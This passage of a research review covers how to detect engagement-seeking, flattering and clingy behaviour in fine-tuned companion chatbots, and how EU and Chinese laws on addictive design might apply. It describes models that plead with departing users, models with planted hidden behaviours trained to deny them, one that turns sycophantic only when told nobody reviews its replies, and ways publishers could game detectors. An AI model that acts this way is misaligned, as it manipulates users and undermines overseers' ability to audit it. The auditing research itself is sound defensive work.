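These figures probably overstate how often the models flatter people in everyday use, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. Even so, one system prompt cut Gemini's flattery score by 57 points, far more than the difference a tester might be looking for between a fine-tune and its base model.

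About 94% of the flattery failures the judge quoted came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. The judge quoted the clearest failure in each conversation, which may not have been the earliest, so some of the flattery may have started sooner. But a test that stopped after one reply would still have missed much of it. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to as many as 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise it as close to continuous cross-examination, a fair objection if the aim is to imitate companion chats.

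Earlier messages can affect a model's replies even when the user isn't applying pressure. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to equally personal messages after different conversations. Models responded differently depending on how much the user had already confided, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. The effect usually lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk. In several behaviours, models differed most consistently from human supporters when users pulled back after opening up. A test for attachment should therefore include users who become more distant as well as users who confide more and more.

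### How far to trust the judges

Researchers usually check a judge model by having people label some of the same replies. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare, so they often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For sycophancy in DarkBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most replies weren't sycophantic, so two judges who nearly always answered no would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance.

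The table gives the average score that each DarkBench judge gave the same set of replies, with its kappa against human labels in brackets.

| Judge | User retention | Sycophancy | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (0.62) | 4% (0.57) | 18% (0.75) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% (0.72) | 8% (0.27) | 40% (0.64) |
| GPT-4o | 77% (0.66) | 13% (0.73) | 35% (0.69) |

The headline results are the same as GPT-4o's. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the average rate of user retention would have been 49% instead of 77%. Claude found the pattern in 12% of its own replies, compared with 42% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o. All three judges gave Llama 3 70B the highest rate, so they are more reliable for finding extreme models than for measuring exact rates.

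Newer judges do better by some measures. On a sample labelled by three people, the FIGS judge's flattery scores agreed with the human verdict more closely (weighted kappa 0.75) than the people agreed with one another (0.60). On a separate sample labelled by one person, the judge's agreement with the labeller was lower, at 0.63. Agreement with trained labellers also doesn't show how a reply feels to the person receiving it. Batzner and colleagues found that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed had measured this.

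### Models that are affectionate on request

Users often ask role-play models for affection, so a high score on a test such as INTIMA may be weak evidence of how such a model was trained.

A tester can get around this by changing the character. Suppose a base model pleads with departing users in 70% of tests when it plays a jealous lover, but in only 2% when it plays a brisk librarian. If a fine-tune pleads in 75% of tests as the lover and 40% as the librarian, the first result looks ordinary, but the second is much more suspicious because nothing in the librarian's role calls for pleading. The tester should also try a plain prompt with no character, and any system prompt the publisher recommends, since many people will use the model in those ways.

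Some releases may stay in one character whatever the prompt says. If a model is clingy even when asked to play a librarian, the behaviour comes from the model and not from the user's request. This doesn't prove that anyone was trying to increase use, because the maker may have wanted a consistent personality.

### Whether scores predict use or harm

A high score on these tests is only weak evidence that a model will keep people talking. Kran and colleagues checked their judges against people who read the same replies. This check can show that a reply seems friendly, but not that it brings users back. Earlier experiments also suggest that the link isn't simple. In the British trial, the most sycophantic version wasn't the one people became most attached to, and Meta's Love-trained chatbots asked fewer follow-up questions than the baseline.

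Farewell tests have better support, because De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies briefly prolong conversations. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues also link flattering advice to some short-term harm. These findings don't establish that a model with a higher benchmark score causes more compulsive use.

A randomised trial could test directly whether the scores predict day-30 retention or how often people exceed their own limits. It would need to let participants chat as much as they liked and include perhaps ten fine-tunes with a wide range of scores. If the scores predicted either outcome, testers could give the scores much more weight.

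### The differential test

For now, a score is most useful when compared with the base model's. A fixed pass mark would flag many fine-tunes for habits inherited from ordinary models. Those models are becoming more relationship-seeking, according to a survey of 100 models by Kirk and colleagues. In a differential test, the tester runs the fine-tune and its base model on the same prompts, with the same system prompt, settings and judge, and takes the difference between their scores as the result.

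Suppose the base model flatters the user in 60% of its replies and the fine-tune does so in 75%. The tester needs to know whether a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each model answers n prompts, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. By convention, researchers treat a z above about 1.96 as statistically significant.

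| Prompts per model | Standard error | z | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 2.3 | 2 to 28 points |
| 660 | 2.5 points | 5.9 | 10 to 20 points |

With 100 prompts, the gap is probably real but could be very small or very large. With 660, there is little doubt that the fine-tune flatters more. DarkBench has 660 prompts in total, but only about 110 of them test any one behaviour, which would give a z of about 2.4. A tester who wants the precision of 660 prompts needs more prompts about flattery, which ELEPHANT could supply.

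Because both models answer the same prompts, the tester can get stronger evidence from a small set by pairing the results. Suppose both models flatter on 55 of the 100 prompts, only the fine-tune on 20, only the base model on 5, and neither on the other 20. The overall rates are still 75% for the fine-tune and 60% for the base model. McNemar's test, which Pulipaka and colleagues used to compare system prompts, uses only the 25 prompts on which the models differ. It gives z = (20 − 5) / √25 = 3, which is stronger evidence than the z of 2.3 from the unpaired test.

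Individual replies are also unreliable evidence because they vary randomly between runs. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated 100 flattery scenarios three times, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict every time, depending on the model, but overall failure rates varied by just 3 to 5 points. A tester can measure this variation by running the base model twice and comparing the results. Repeating a few prompts many times does not remove the need for more prompts, because the results might apply only to those few situations.

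Using one judge for both models removes some of the judge's bias from the comparison. If the judge is equally strict with both, the difference between their scores will be more reliable than either score. But if it mistakes a cheerful tone for flattery, a fine-tune that is merely more cheerful will still look worse. A large z-score shows that the models differ on the test, but people still need to read some of the replies to see how.

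### When the base model is a poor yardstick

The test loses much of its power when the base model already has a very high score. Qwen3-8B, the base of the companion model EmerV, scored 91% for user retention in English on DarkBench+, so a fine-tune of it can score at most nine points higher. Even one that scored 97% would give a z of only about 1.9 with 110 prompts. The fine-tune might be far more possessive than Qwen3-8B without scoring much higher, because a yes-or-no judge would count a polite offer to chat every day the same as a desperate plea.

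A tester can deal with this by grading intensity on a scale, or by choosing situations in which the base model rarely misbehaves. Saying goodbye may be a better test than asking for friendship, since an ordinary assistant has little reason to object to the user leaving. It also makes sense to report the fine-tune's own score alongside its difference from the base model's, because a fine-tune that is no worse than an extremely flattering base model may still be bad for its users.

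A false or unhelpful entry in the base-model field can be more damaging. Suppose an ordinary model flatters in 60% of replies, someone fine-tunes it into a companion that flatters in 75%, and a third person lightly trains the companion further and reaches 77%. If the last publisher truthfully names the companion as the base, the test finds a difference of two points, and z is below 1 even with 660 prompts. Comparing the final model with the original gives a difference of 17 points and a z of about 6.8, so the test against the named base misses nearly all of the change.

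A dishonest publisher could get the same result by naming an unrelated, equally flattering model as the base. If a publisher mistakenly listed the 60% model as the base for a fine-tune of the 75% model, the fine-tuning would appear to have increased flattery even if it hadn't. Choosing a base for comparison is even harder with merged models, which may have several parents with very different scores.

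Even the correct base model can be an unfair comparison. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the raw OLMo 3 model's ELEPHANT score by 31 points, so a hobbyist who turned a raw model into a normal chatbot could produce a similar difference without trying to increase engagement. For such a release, a finished chat model built from the same raw model would be a better comparison. Testers may also need to examine the weights to establish which model a release was really built from. They may also need to look for behaviour that appears only in some contexts, because an average over standard prompts can hide it.

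### Scoring replies with an engagement model

There may be a more direct way to detect engagement training. What follows is an inference from how developers use reward models, not a method that researchers have shown to work on community releases. A tester could take a reward model trained on usage data, such as the data Chai released, and use it to score replies from a fine-tune and its base model. For each prompt xᵢ, the result would be

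dᵢ = r(xᵢ, fine-tune's reply) − r(xᵢ, base model's reply)

If the average d over 400 prompts were 0.15, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 1 / √400 = 0.05 and z would be 3. The fine-tune's replies would then look more like ones that had kept users talking, even if no judge could name what made them engaging. This test could catch a model that holds attention through suspense or unfinished stories, which tests for flattery would miss.

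Some evidence suggests that testing with a reward model could work. Meta's reward model for Love reactions closely predicted how users would respond to ten versions of its chatbot (r = 0.95), and Chai's reward model worked on a fine-tune it hadn't been built for. The test should work best when the publisher selected training examples with a reward model built from the same public data as the tester's, because this would have raised the score the tester measures.

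Before anyone relied on the detector, researchers would have to show that scores based on Chai's 2023 data still predict what people do with current chatbots. They would also have to separate engagement training from good writing, because people keep reading good stories, and a hobbyist's model trained on excellent fiction should therefore score higher too. A fair trial would compare fine-tunes of the same base models, some trained for engagement, some for warmth or literary quality, and some on unrelated tasks. The detector would need to pick out the engagement-trained group after accounting for reply length and quality, and do so on base models it had not seen before.

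Publishers could also game a public detector. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their FIGS judge to train models or filter data, because a model can learn to score well with the judge without behaving better. A publisher could similarly use an engagement detector to filter training data, discarding the examples the detector scored highly and keeping those that held users' attention in ways it missed.

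## Audits for hidden behaviour and comparisons with the base model

The tests described so far use prompts or simulated users that the tester chooses in advance. They work well for a model that flatters everyone, but less well for one that misbehaves only late in a conversation or only with certain people, because the tester has to think of those situations first.

Suppose a companion model begs users to stay, but only when they have mentioned being lonely, have chatted for at least ten turns and then try to leave. A prompt list might include lonely users, long conversations and goodbyes without combining all three. Covering every combination of ten kinds of user, four conversation lengths and five situations would take 200 scripts, or 2,000 conversations if the tester ran each script ten times. Fixed scripts also become less realistic as conversations get longer, because the user's fifth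 message may make no sense after the model's fourth reply.

Researchers have found such conditional behaviour in ordinary models and can train it into others. Earlier research cited by Kane and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress only after several exchanges. Kane and colleagues also built a sycophantic model from Qwen3-8B that endorsed users' faulty reasoning if its system prompt said that nobody reviewed its replies, and corrected the reasoning otherwise. They tried ten ways of getting the model to reveal this habit, with 100 replies for each, but none distinguished it from a matched model without the habit.

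### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model that questions another model, follows up on suspicious replies and proposes what is wrong. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tested an early version on a model with a planted secret goal, which the agent found in 42% of attempts. In one run, the agent examined the model's internal activity, which suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking questions. Three of four human teams had already found the same model's goal, but people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

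AuditBench lets researchers repeat the exercise on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using four training recipes, which produced 56 models. Half the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations. After it had produced 25,000 tokens itself, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model. With ordinary questioning alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

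Four of the planted behaviours are close to engagement-seeking, and the results for them varied widely.

| Planted behaviour | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Compliments the user, within reason | Ordinary questioning found it reliably |
| Emotional Bond | Steers conversations towards attachment | Ordinary questioning found it reliably |
| Defer-To-Users | Agrees with users' mistakes | Ordinary questioning found it in 17 of 64 runs |
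| Increasing Pep | Gets drastically more upbeat as the conversation continues | Agents given written summaries of long conversations mistook it for sycophancy |

Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that flattery and emotional bonding were easy to find because they appeared in nearly every reply. This is encouraging, since someone who builds a clingy companion probably wants most users to notice its affection. But ordinary chat models also flatter people, so an agent with ten guesses could reasonably include flattery for almost any model. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

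The agent usually missed deference, which is closer to what experts consider the clearest form of sycophancy. It did much better when given results from Petri, an automated auditing tool that turns short written scenarios into long conversations. The team ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, for up to 15 turns, and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations. The agent then found deference in 41 of 64 runs (64%), up from 27% without Petri, probably because some models defer only when the user persists.

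Across all the behaviours, however, Petri slightly lowered the success rate, to 30.9%. Most of its standard scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with flattery or companionship. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Auditors of companion models would do better to write new scenarios about companionship.

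For Increasing Pep, Petri's summaries correctly described the growing enthusiasm, but the agents mislabelled it as sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. An auditor who finds rising enthusiasm should therefore test separately whether the model also agrees with false claims.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which includes Petri audits for sycophancy, reports that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material the auditor has been given. The auditor should therefore have the same material when it tests the fine-tuned model and the base model. Petri's judge can also score how realistic a scenario was and whether the model seemed to recognise it as a test, which helps in deciding which conversations to trust.

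### Why the best tool may help less with companions

The most successful tool in AuditBench raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, agents that had to write their own openings did no better than with ordinary questioning, and in two-thirds of runs they never used plain-text completion.

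The 58.0% figure is probably too optimistic for community companions, which hobbyists usually train on conversations. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. All four groups were the same size, so its average on the two groups trained on conversations must have been about 31% ((4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) ÷ 2). The tool may do better on models trained on documents about their own behaviour because they produce similar documents when they continue plain text. Models trained on conversations are less likely to do this.

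One of the runners-up may be more useful for this purpose. It has the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, which can reveal what kind of people appeared in the training conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues used it on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this behaviour. When the model wrote user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version trained on conversations.

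A companion model trained on thousands of chats in which users try to leave might similarly generate simulated users who keep saying goodbye. This would be a clue to both its training data and its behaviour, but nobody appears to have tested the idea on companion models.

### Training a small share of the weights

Another approach is to train the suspect model a little further and see how readily it picks up a behaviour. Kane and colleagues call their version limited-parameter fine-tuning. They reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly.

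The tester first collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour. The software trains the model on them but lets only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights change. At regular intervals, a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears in replies to new prompts. The tester repeats the training with all of those weights free to change and calculates

R = score after training a share p of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

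If the scores are 60 and 75, R is 0.8, so the restricted training recovered most of the behaviour. The tester then repeats the procedure on a comparison model that should lack the tendency. A much lower R for that model suggests that the suspect model already had some of the tendency before the restricted training.

The choice of p matters because neither model learns anything if too few weights can change, while both learn the behaviour easily if too many can, and the difference between them disappears. In the AuditBench experiments, the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of an adapter's weights could change.

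Those experiments used 200 training examples for each behaviour, which were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it. For Emotional Bond, the prompts asked for advice about human relationships. In one, the user's partner had become less talkative while finishing a project, and the training reply included the line "I feel a lasting personal bond with you". Neither the Emotional Bond model nor plain Qwen3-14B often made such claims before this training. After both received the same limited training, the Emotional Bond model made them more often. The method distinguished all seven planted-behaviour models the team tried from Qwen3-14B.

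The Flattery model was not among the seven because it had failed the earlier check that it showed its behaviour clearly enough. The wording of that check may explain the failure, since the judge looked for unwarranted praise of poor work in place of honest criticism, while the model was trained to flatter sensibly and appropriately. A model that compliments the user and then lists the faults in their essay would behave as trained but still score low. The result therefore doesn't show that limited training fails to detect flattery. The method did separate the sycophantic Qwen3-8B model from its matched comparison model when only 5% of the weights could change.

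It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of an adapter's weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

A community companion trained on affectionate chats, with no aim of maximising engagement, would probably still learn to claim a personal bond faster than its base model, just as a model trained on French would probably learn Italian faster. So a fairer comparison would be with another warm companion built from the same base. Kane and colleagues had matched comparison models for the ones they built themselves, but compared the AuditBench models only with plain Qwen3-14B.

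The tester also has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and a positive result doesn't show when the model behaves that way with real users. Kane and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and have not established how often it gives false positives or misses a behaviour.

### Comparing activity inside the two models

Anyone who has both a fine-tune and its base model can also compare what happens inside them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text. One of their examples was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The comparison had six steps:

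1. The software ran the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the base model and the fine-tune.
2. At the middle layer of each model, it recorded the internal activity for each of the first five tokens. Each recording, h, is a long list of numbers.
3. It subtracted the base model's activity from the fine-tune's and averaged the result over all the samples:

   δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tune − hⱼ in the base model), for each token position j

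Changes that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out, which leaves a constant shift.
4. It inserted this shift into a prompt designed to make a model name the words the shift represents. The results included "stocks", "options" and "investments".
5. It added a multiple of the shift to the fine-tune's activity while the model answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.
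6. An investigator agent read these results and could question both models. It concluded that someone had trained the fine-tune on speculative investing, with a bias towards risky strategies.

The team repeated this with 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that saw the internal evidence and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. When it could ask no questions, it identified the subject for 82%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but saw none of the internal evidence did so for only 39%. Specific details were harder to find. The agent with internal evidence and five questions scored at least 4 out of 5 on these details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent limited to questions.

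These figures don't carry over directly to flattering models, because the 33 fine-tunes had been trained for other behaviours: 20 had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) found that tools for reading a model's internal activity barely helped with models trained on conversations, raising the success rate from 33.5% to 34.4% in the easier of the two groups. But those tools didn't subtract the base model's activity from the fine-tune's, so comparing the two may work better.

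### Measuring a particular trait

The activation comparison is a general search for what has changed, whereas a persona vector can measure whether a model has moved towards a particular trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To build a vector for sycophancy, a tester could instruct the base model to be sycophantic in one set of conversations and candid in another, then subtract its average internal activity in the candid set from its average in the sycophantic set. The result, v, is a direction in the model's activity associated with sycophancy, much like the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a model more relationship-seeking.

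The tester can then run the fine-tune and the base model on the same prompts, take the average difference in activity, δ, and calculate how far it points along v:

s = (δ · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If δ is (0.6, 0.2, −0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.6, 0), with length 1, then s = 0.48 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.60. The length of δ is about 0.64, so most of the change lies in the sycophantic direction. If s were close to zero, the model would have changed in some other way.

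A large s is a reason to look more closely at the model's replies. It doesn't show that users would notice a difference, and the direction may also reflect related qualities such as warmth. A tester could check for the effect of warmth by measuring s in fine-tunes that researchers trained to be warm but accurate.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried persona vectors for pirate, Shakespearean, paranoid and cartoonishly evil characters, and found them less useful than other steering vectors for exposing planted behaviours. But they used the vectors to alter the models' replies, not to measure how much training had changed the models, and none of the characters was sycophantic. The result is therefore only weak evidence against using a sycophancy vector to compare a fine-tune with its base model.

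### Getting a model to describe its training

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to get fine-tunes to describe their own habits. The team built hundreds of fine-tunes with known behaviours from one base model, then trained a single adapter that made these fine-tunes describe what they had learned. The same adapter can be added to other fine-tunes of that base. An investigator agent using it succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested.

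An adapter trained to make fine-tuned models describe their own behaviour could suit a model hub, where thousands of releases share a few popular bases. Building the adapter takes a lot of compute, but applying it to another fine-tune takes little. The main problem is false positives. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter often makes it describe one anyway.

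Another of their tests, which bears directly on intent, used a model that researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's biases through dozens of habits. The model described 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. But even with the adapter, it never mentioned that it was trying to get high reward scores. An engagement-trained companion might likewise describe its habit of ending replies with teasers without indicating that it had been trained to keep people talking.

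### Comparing the models' replies

A tester can do much of this without looking inside the models. The tester gives both models the same varied prompts, then uses a third model to suggest consistent differences between their replies. This can reveal a behaviour the tester hadn't thought of, whereas the differential test measures one chosen in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods of this kind are competitive with more elaborate ones.

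Suppose the third model reads 300 pairs and suggests 20 differences, including that the fine-tune often ends its replies with a personal question. The tester should check each suggestion on new prompts, because the suggestions came from the original replies, which will therefore seem to support them. Even on new prompts, if none of the 20 differences were real and the checks were independent, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A simple remedy is to divide that threshold by 20, to 0.25%.

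If the fine-tune ends 62 of 200 new replies (31%) with a personal question and the base model ends 24 of 200 (12%) with one, the difference gives a z of about 4.8, which easily passes the stricter threshold.

Sheshadri and colleagues used text comparison and activation differences to check three of their own models for side effects. The models sometimes invented facts about themselves, went off topic or produced inappropriate content. Nobody had intended these behaviours, so they were probably by-products of the training.

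An earlier check found that some models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. The researchers traced this to a mistake in their training data, though in a companion it might look like a trick to keep the conversation going. In a targeted test, the worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of replies. After they corrected the data and retrained the model, the rate fell to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

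### When training leaves a fainter trace

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones learned from real engagement data. Minder and colleagues think their method works because every training example shares a subject. The model can predict the examples better by always favouring that subject, which produces the constant shift that the method detects. When they removed the shift, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

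More varied training leaves much weaker traces. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. Mixing unrelated web text into the narrow training data also weakened the signal, even when the added text was only a tenth the size of the original data. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models sometimes learned the intended facts less well with the extra text, but this was a serious problem for only one of the three models tested.

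How well the comparison works on a community release therefore probably depends on how the publisher trained the model. A small adapter trained only on declarations of love is likely to leave a clear trace, but its model card will usually already say that it is a romantic companion. A publisher who used an engagement reward model to select the best replies to thousands of varied prompts, then trained on those replies, would be harder to catch. The examples might cover cooking, homework and films, and share only a slightly better chance of keeping the user talking. The difference from the base model could then be faint or hard to describe, even if the model had become noticeably more engaging.

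To find out, researchers would need test models trained on real engagement data, and others trained on equally varied data that wasn't selected for engagement. AuditBench's models can't be used for this, because each was directly taught a behaviour chosen in advance. AuditBench acknowledges that this may make them easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely from training.

### Merged models and uncertain ancestry

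A tester who doesn't know exactly which model a release came from can sometimes compare it with an earlier ancestor instead. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tunes with the raw model that the chat version was made from. The difference then included all the ordinary chatbot training as well as the narrow training. The traces of the narrow training were weaker, but the agent identified its subject about as well as before. The test covered only models trained on false facts, in two model families, but it suggests that a publisher can't always hide a change by naming an intermediate fine-tune as the base, because the tester can compare the release with an earlier model.

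Merging is likely to cause more trouble. Suppose someone merges a companion model and a coding model that share a base, using 30% of the companion's weight changes and 70% of the coding model's. If the shift in activity is roughly proportional to the change in weights, the companion's trace will have about 30% of its original strength and will appear alongside a stronger coding trace. The agent might reasonably conclude that the release was a programming assistant. The companion's behaviour could still appear whenever a user talked about their feelings, because the coding examples may have had little effect on such conversations.

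If a publisher merges a coding model with a companion model and names both, the tester can compare the merged model with each of them and with the original base. A habit that appears in the companion model and the merged model, but not in the coding model or the base, probably came from the companion model. If the publisher doesn't name the two models, the tester can still compare the merged model's replies with the base model's in conversations about loneliness and relationships as well as programming. This could reveal clingy behaviour without identifying the companion model it came from.

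## Laws on manipulative and addictive design, and whom they reach

An audit may show that a companion fine-tune produces pleas to stay far more often than its base model does when users try to leave. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on what a regulator or claimant must prove and who is legally responsible for the model. Some laws apply based on a design's purpose, some based on its effect on users, and some based on whether a product has a listed feature. Nearly all apply to companies that offer a service, but few clearly apply to someone who only publishes model weights.

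### Purpose: the EU's AI Act and China's draft rules

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Under Article 5, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
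3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers "objective or effect", so a regulator with good evidence of the effect on users doesn't need the training code or the maker's private messages. Under the Act's recitals, the company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm.

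The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is decent evidence of a manipulative technique and a changed decision, but an extra minute or so of chat is not significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of harm that accumulates, such as months of lost sleep, and the four-week British trial found no average harm to wellbeing. The ban could probably reach a companion that had contributed to a user's breakdown, but it is much less likely to reach one that only tries to keep users chatting.

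Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, and this ban requires significant harm too.

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from many of its rules, but not from Article 5, so a hobbyist can't avoid the ban by giving a model away. The Act's distinction between models and systems may offer a better defence. The ban covers AI systems, and according to the recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An adapter on a model hub looks more like a component than a system. If its publisher also hosts a demo page where visitors can chat with it, they have probably put a system into service.

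China's internet regulator included a more direct test of purpose in its first draft of rules for humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. An internal document setting such a goal would be the obvious evidence. Meta's published aim of improving engagement would not be enough by itself, since people can use a product more without depending on it. The draft also required specific features, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave an emotional companion, and it barred providers from obstructing a user's exit. Testers could check the exit rule simply by trying to end a conversation.

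### Effects on users: TikTok and the KIDS Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their free choice. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out two large gaps in this rule. It applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices already covered by the EU's main consumer-protection directive or its data-protection law. An online platform, in this sense, is a service that publicly shares material its users supply. An app where people publish characters for others may qualify, but one that offers only private chats with a single companion probably doesn't.

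The Commission's best-known case on addictive design relies on a different part of the Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing.

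The Commission's evidence included minors' use of the app at night and how often people reopened it (PocketGamer.biz, *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*). It also warned that constant rewards could put users into an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control. The Commission didn't have to show that TikTok had made any particular person ill, because the alleged breach was a failure to deal with a foreseeable risk. Such a failure is much easier to prove than significant harm under the AI Act. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

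This approach suits a company with detailed usage logs and a legal duty to study them. The risk rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes most companion apps. Smaller platforms accessible to minors must still protect them, but micro and small enterprises are exempt (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). When people run an adapter on their own computers, nobody has logs to examine.

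The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, is aimed more directly at chatbots. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are micro or small firms, monitor them afterwards.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives the example of an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is obviously harmful, but the pattern could create dependence over several months. A provider would have to predict this dependence before launch, and short tests would predict it poorly, as the British trial showed.

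The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This could weaken the minor's attachment to the chatbot and reduce some personalised flattery. Without the exception, a chatbot might miss a warning sign because it couldn't use a minor's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts.

Roeingh points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address how models are trained. A company that deploys a model that someone else fine-tuned would be responsible for its behaviour with children, while the person who fine-tuned it might have no duty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, supports the duties on providers. Its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) calls for protections that are clearly defined and independently verified. Behavioural audits could supply some of that verification,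 but someone would first have to decide which test results indicate a likely dependency.

### Listed features: the Digital Fairness Act

When a law lists banned features, the regulator does not have to prove harm in each case. The Commission took this approach in part of its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

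The proposal would ban ten deceptive designs outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that keeps pleading after the user has said goodbye is arguably making such repeated attempts. A separate general ban on manipulative interfaces closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would cover every trader with an online interface, including the provider of a private companion app.

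Article 17 would set milder rules for features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn them off. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the duty covers features designed to encourage compulsive use and those whose makers could reasonably foresee it. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A regulator could therefore act against manipulation by free companion apps even when users lose only time.

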